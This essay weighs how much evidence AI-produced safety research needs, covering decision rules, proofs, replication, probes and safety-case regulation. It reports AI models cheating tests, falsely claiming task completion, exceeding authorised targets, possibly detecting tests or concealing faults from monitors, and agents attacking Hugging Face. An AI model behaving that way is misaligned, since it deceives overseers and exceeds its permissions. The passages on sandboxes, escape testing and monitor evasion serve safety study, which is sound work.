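Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no score can settle. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected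 both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering but judged their evidence badly. One tested a few possible warning signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that the model contained no useful signals. In safety research, the same mistake could lead an agent to claim there is no danger after only a weak search for it.

Yet these errors were easy to see, which counts against the argument. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting results to support a stronger conclusion. The agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments did not support them. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

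The experiment does not show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

The human reviewers were also unusually well prepared, since they had spent months on the same questions, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

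### Convincing errors and measured rates of cheating

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five small unsolved problems from their own specialty, combinatorial optimization. The model solved three almost correctly, and one of those solutions refuted their own conjecture. Its false proofs for the other two looked convincing at first, and only a detailed examination revealed deep flaws. GPT-5 is too old for its error rate to be strong evidence about current models. But Feldman and Karbasi limited their study to five problems and one model because checking the proofs took so long, and a better model that writes more proofs in ordinary prose would create more of that work.

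AI systems also cheat or claim success when they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published for impossible tasks. OpenAI later tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. It designed this test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Model | Behaviour | Rate |
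|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | Went beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Went beyond the authorised target | 0% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The first three show how models behave when they cannot succeed honestly, which may happen often in research on an unsolved problem. Rates on ordinary tasks can be much lower, as the 2.4% among Anthropic's automated researchers suggests.

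Cheating can also mislead people about a model's abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

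Astra's 0% is the newest of these results and, taken at face value, is evidence against the idea that such faults get worse as models become more capable. But a clean test record does not rule out rare failures or the possibility that the model detected that it was being tested.

METR warned in June, before Astra's release, that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. This removes some of the evidence that could have ruled out concealment, though it does not show that Astra hides anything.

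If both high and low rates of cheating count as grounds for worry, then cheating rates cannot test the argument. A fairer test would use research whose flaws somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The share of hidden errors that the second team missed would directly measure the false acceptance rate, which none of the experiments on automated research has measured. They also suggest giving non-experts problems whose answers experts can mark.

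## What a higher bar for unverifiable methods would require

Companies do not know the false acceptance rate for safety research done by AI systems, but they already have to decide which of its results to rely on. The evidential bar is the strength of evidence they demand before relying on a result. As AI takes over more of the research, there are three reasons to raise this bar, and each calls for a different remedy.

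### Weaker review, cheaper proofs and more authority

The most direct reason for a higher bar is that reviewers may miss more flaws in unverifiable methods, which would make an accepted method less likely to be sound. This reason would no longer apply if someone measured the false acceptance rate and found it low.

Falling proof costs change what it means when a result has no proof. Suppose a claimed theorem has an 80% chance of being true, and AI systems try to prove it in Lean without success. If they would find a proof of a true theorem of this kind 90% of the time, the chance that it is true falls to 29%:

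```
0.8 · 0.1 / (0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29
```

If attempts to prove the claim would succeed only 10% of the time even if it were true, a failed attempt is weak evidence against it, and the chance that it is true is still 78%. This calculation works only for claims that can be stated formally. Nobody could prove that a model is honest even if it were, so the lack of a proof is no evidence against its honesty.

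Errors also do more harm as AI systems gain authority. A mistake in a paper that people discuss for a year does limited damage, but it can do far more if an AI system uses the paper to decide which safeguards its successor needs. The added harm would justify a higher bar even if research and review stayed as good as they are now, but people could also respond by giving AI systems less authority.

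### When to rely on a method

Let p be the probability that a method is sound, B the benefit of relying on it if it is sound, and L the loss if it is flawed. Compared with not using the method, the expected gain is p · B − (1 − p) · L, which is positive when

```
p > L / (L + B)
```

If the loss equals the benefit, p only has to exceed 50%. If the loss is ten times the benefit, p has to exceed about 91%, and if it is a thousand times the benefit, about 99.9%. In general, the odds that the method is sound have to be greater than L/B.

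Weaker review lowers p, and more authority raises L. Proofs that take less work make it practical to find out whether a method is sound. If p is 80% and the loss is ten times the benefit, nobody should rely on the method without further checking. A decisive check would let people use the method in the 80% of cases where it is sound, so it is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.8B.

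The rule breaks down if L is infinite, because no probability below 100% is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to have this effect. It recommends a principle from British safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since no precaution is out of proportion to an infinite loss. But it does explain why it matters that proofs become easy to get, because a developer who leaves out an easy proof can't say that getting it was impracticable.

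### Four ways to raise the bar

The 2024 post *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* is associated with the simplest requirement, that every theoretical result have a machine-checked proof. This would have caught the mistake in the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem, but it would not have shown whether real arguments are as insensitive to small errors as the theorem requires. The requirement also would not apply to most safety research, which makes no mathematical claim.

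Independent replication works for more kinds of research. Suppose a method has an even chance of being sound, and a replication always confirms a sound method but also confirms 5% of flawed ones. One successful replication raises the odds that the method is sound to 20 to 1, which is enough to justify risking a loss ten times the benefit. Three raise them to 8,000 to 1 if the replications make their errors independently. But if one flawed method in 100 has a flaw that every replication misses, no number of successes can raise the odds above 100 to 1, so replication alone cannot justify risking a loss a thousand times the benefit.

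A higher bar could also require developers to list every unproved assumption. Proof assistants already make this easy for theorems. Lean, for example, can print the axioms that a proof uses. Listing the assumptions behind a whole safety argument would show how quickly small doubts add up. If an argument needs 20 assumptions and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all are true may be as low as 80%, which is too low if being wrong would cause a loss ten times the benefit of being right. People cannot tell from the list alone whether it is complete. If an AI reviewer names a missing assumption, people can usually check whether it matters, but they have no similar way to check a reviewer's conclusion that nothing is missing.

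Finally, people could limit what an unverifiable method may justify. If a company has a training method that seems to make models honest, it might use the method to justify continuing research in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, but not giving the model access to the internet. This reduces L instead of raising p. It also moves part of the safety argument from the model to the sandbox, where proof is more practical because "no message leaves this partition" is far easier to specify than honesty. seL4 similarly protected the HACMS helicopter's critical code.

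OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. These tests cannot rule out an escape route that no model has found yet.

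### Evidence from inside the model

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the right evidence for a safety claim depends on the claim. They call a claim fragile, even if it is true, when no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability, or put limits on its bias. But such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because the model may conceal one during testing. For claims of that kind, they want evidence from the model's internal activity, and they describe a trial in enough detail for two laboratories to run it.

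The developer starts with a narrow claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. It then supplies three pieces of evidence:

1. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can tell when a request is of the forbidden kind.
2. Disabling certain components makes the model refuse less often, which suggests that those components cause the refusals.
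3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the training produced this mechanism.

An independent verifier repeats the work inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret. Someone other than the developer sets minimum scores in advance, and the computing budget is fixed at, say, one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the replication fails.

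In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is useful for monitoring, but a probe that misses 1% to 5% of known deceptive answers cannot establish that deception is absent. A developer could also train a model to produce the expected signals even if those signals play no part in making the model safe. Seth and Sankarapu require three kinds of evidence partly to make this harder.

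They propose a voluntary trial because the methods are immature. Probes and smaller experiments are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure is not yet feasible on models with more than 400 billion. If the evidence cannot be reproduced, they want laws to require narrower claims from developers. That is a sensible fallback, because a regulator gains little from demanding a claim that nobody can support.

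### What companies and governments ask for now

Current standards for frontier AI rely mainly on tests, documents and structured arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

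The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines that apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should review training data, attack their own sandboxes and monitor what agents do. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

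Many of the other requirements concern who decides whether a training run goes ahead. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes a written dissent, in which another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and the training team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security vulnerability, so a listed assumption that turns out to be false can halt training.

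None of these measures is a proof, and it is unclear how much risk they leave. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines far better than existing practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of known risks. The post also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

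In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, proposing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI expects that applying the standards will always take some judgement, so "demonstrate" means persuading a competent reviewer.

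Four outside organisations are also assessing OpenAI's models. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Much of the question about internal use can be answered from records.

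Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how such removals affect what readers can judge. Outsiders can therefore get a second opinion, but they may be unable to reproduce it. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement gives assessors less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

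Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases could include formal proofs because engineers had built the system to a precise specification. But developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update the model outside the user's control. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside experiments, expert opinion and data from real use, but do not require them.

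*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is more sceptical. It expects formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing doubts about their practicality for much simpler software. AI systems that write proofs have weakened the objection that proofs take too much work, but it is still difficult to specify what a general-purpose model should do.

Laws require even less. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. The evidence accepted from developers is mostly test results and documentation, even in laws about catastrophic risks. This is true of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required an outside party to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 relies on disclosure and incident reports instead. Seth and Sankarapu checked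 only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, so their comparison is a rough guide to the others.

Company policies have mostly followed the same approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies combined tests of dangerous abilities with conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by calling for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Requiring the developer to make this case sets a higher bar than an absence of bad test results, but people must still judge the argument.

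A government can also block a release without stating any standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argued in June 2026 that the United States had in effect begun to require approval for frontier models, but that nobody knew what a company had to show to get it. Developers cannot gather the right evidence without knowing the standard.

### Would researchers prove the wrong things?

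If laboratories accept theoretical work only with a formal proof, researchers have a reason to choose questions they can formalise. A team could spend a year on theorems about small networks while nobody studies how a capable model might hide its aims. AI-written proofs make this worse, because a company could easily fill a safety case with thousands of valid but irrelevant theorems.

Seth and Sankarapu describe a similar tendency with behavioural tests. Commercial pressure to move quickly, competition between countries and convenience favour evidence that is easy to collect. Once laws accept that evidence, later laws tend to copy the standard. A legal requirement for proof could similarly entrench theorems that are easy to prove.

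A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It would require a formal proof only where a safety argument already depends on a mathematical claim, and reviewers would disregard a theorem until somebody explained which danger it helps to exclude. Researchers could still evade the rule by presenting a doubtful theorem as an informal intuition, so reviewers would have to notice when an argument depends on such a theorem.

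Choosing which theorem to prove also takes judgement that no proof checker can supply. Choosing what to measure in an experiment takes similar judgement. Suppose two laboratories measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal. One finds one millisecond, the other finds ten, and both results replicate. The first laboratory measured how fast the chemical left the gap between the cells, and wrongly assumed that it left only by reabsorption. Repeating the experiment won't reveal this mistake. Someone has to ask whether the experiment measured the right thing, just as someone has to ask whether a safety theorem is about the right property.

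A proof requirement would not remove human judgement, but proof can reduce how much is needed, because nobody has to check the derivation by hand. This help is limited for research that Carlsmith calls conceptual, which nobody can test before relying on it.

### Safeguards that nobody has proved

Most safeguards that work on today's large models came from experiments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a frontier model. A company that refused every unproved method would have to give up this training and most of its monitoring, which would probably make its models more dangerous.

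The objection rules out a general ban, but the decision rule does not lead to one. If a company adds deliberative alignment to its existing protections and the method turns out to be flawed, the company has wasted some effort but is about as safe as before. L is small, so moderate evidence is enough to justify adding the method. If the company instead removes its sandbox because the tests went well, the same flaw could lead to a catastrophe, so the same evidence does not justify that decision.

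The two uses are hard to keep apart. Staff who see a scheming rate below 1% may check alerts less carefully, even if nobody has formally decided to rely on the new training. A limit on what a method may justify therefore has to cover gradual changes in how people work as well as the decision to deploy.

### The cost of waiting

Stricter evidence takes time and money. When OpenAI tightened security in the summer of 2026, its frontier research faced significant costs and delays as a result, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. Proofs would add further costs. During delays, patients wait for treatments that better AI might have found, and a less careful rival may take the lead.

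The decision rule can include this cost. If waiting costs D, a method is worth using when

```
p > (L − D) / (L + B)
```

| Loss if the method is flawed | Waiting costs nothing | Waiting costs B | Waiting costs 5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | 91% | 82% | 45% |
| 1,000B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Delay changes the required probability a great deal for moderate risks and very little for extreme ones, unless the delay itself makes an extreme loss more likely. Suppose a company's refusal to proceed adds 30 percentage points to the chance that a rival causes a loss of 1,000B. D is then 300B, and the required probability falls from 99.9% to 70%. This kind of argument could justify almost any gamble, so the 30-point estimate needs as much evidence as the safety method. It should include only risk that going ahead would prevent, not risk the rival would create either way.

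OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These pauses show that competing companies sometimes delay development, but not that they would accept a long delay.

A common bar would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its own pause as a reason for shared standards. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the company's chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.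 Companies could safely wait for one another only if they had a trustworthy way to check who had reached a threshold.

### Confidence that a proof does not justify

A proof can also make people too confident. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. A formal proof could be especially persuasive in such a safety case, because few managers can read one and "mathematically proven" sounds final.

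Suppose a company proves that a control method is safe in its world model, which has a 90% chance of being accurate. Going ahead gains B if the model is accurate and loses 10B if it is wrong, because the method then gives no protection. A manager who treats the proof as certain expects to gain B, but the true expected result is 0.9B − 0.1 · 10B, a loss of 0.1B. The proof may have raised the chance of safety from 60% to 90% and still led to a worse decision, because the manager would not have gone ahead without it.

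Evidence from inside a model carries the same danger. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people may mistake "the probe reproduced" for "the property is verified". Test results can mislead too, but their limits are often more obvious because a test plainly covers only some cases.

Companies can reduce the danger by having somebody who does not benefit from a favourable answer estimate how likely each proof's assumptions are to hold, and attaching that estimate to the proof. They can also keep the monitoring they would have used without the proof. If a company plans to pay for the proof by cutting that monitoring, the proof's assumptions have to meet the bar that the monitoring helped to meet.
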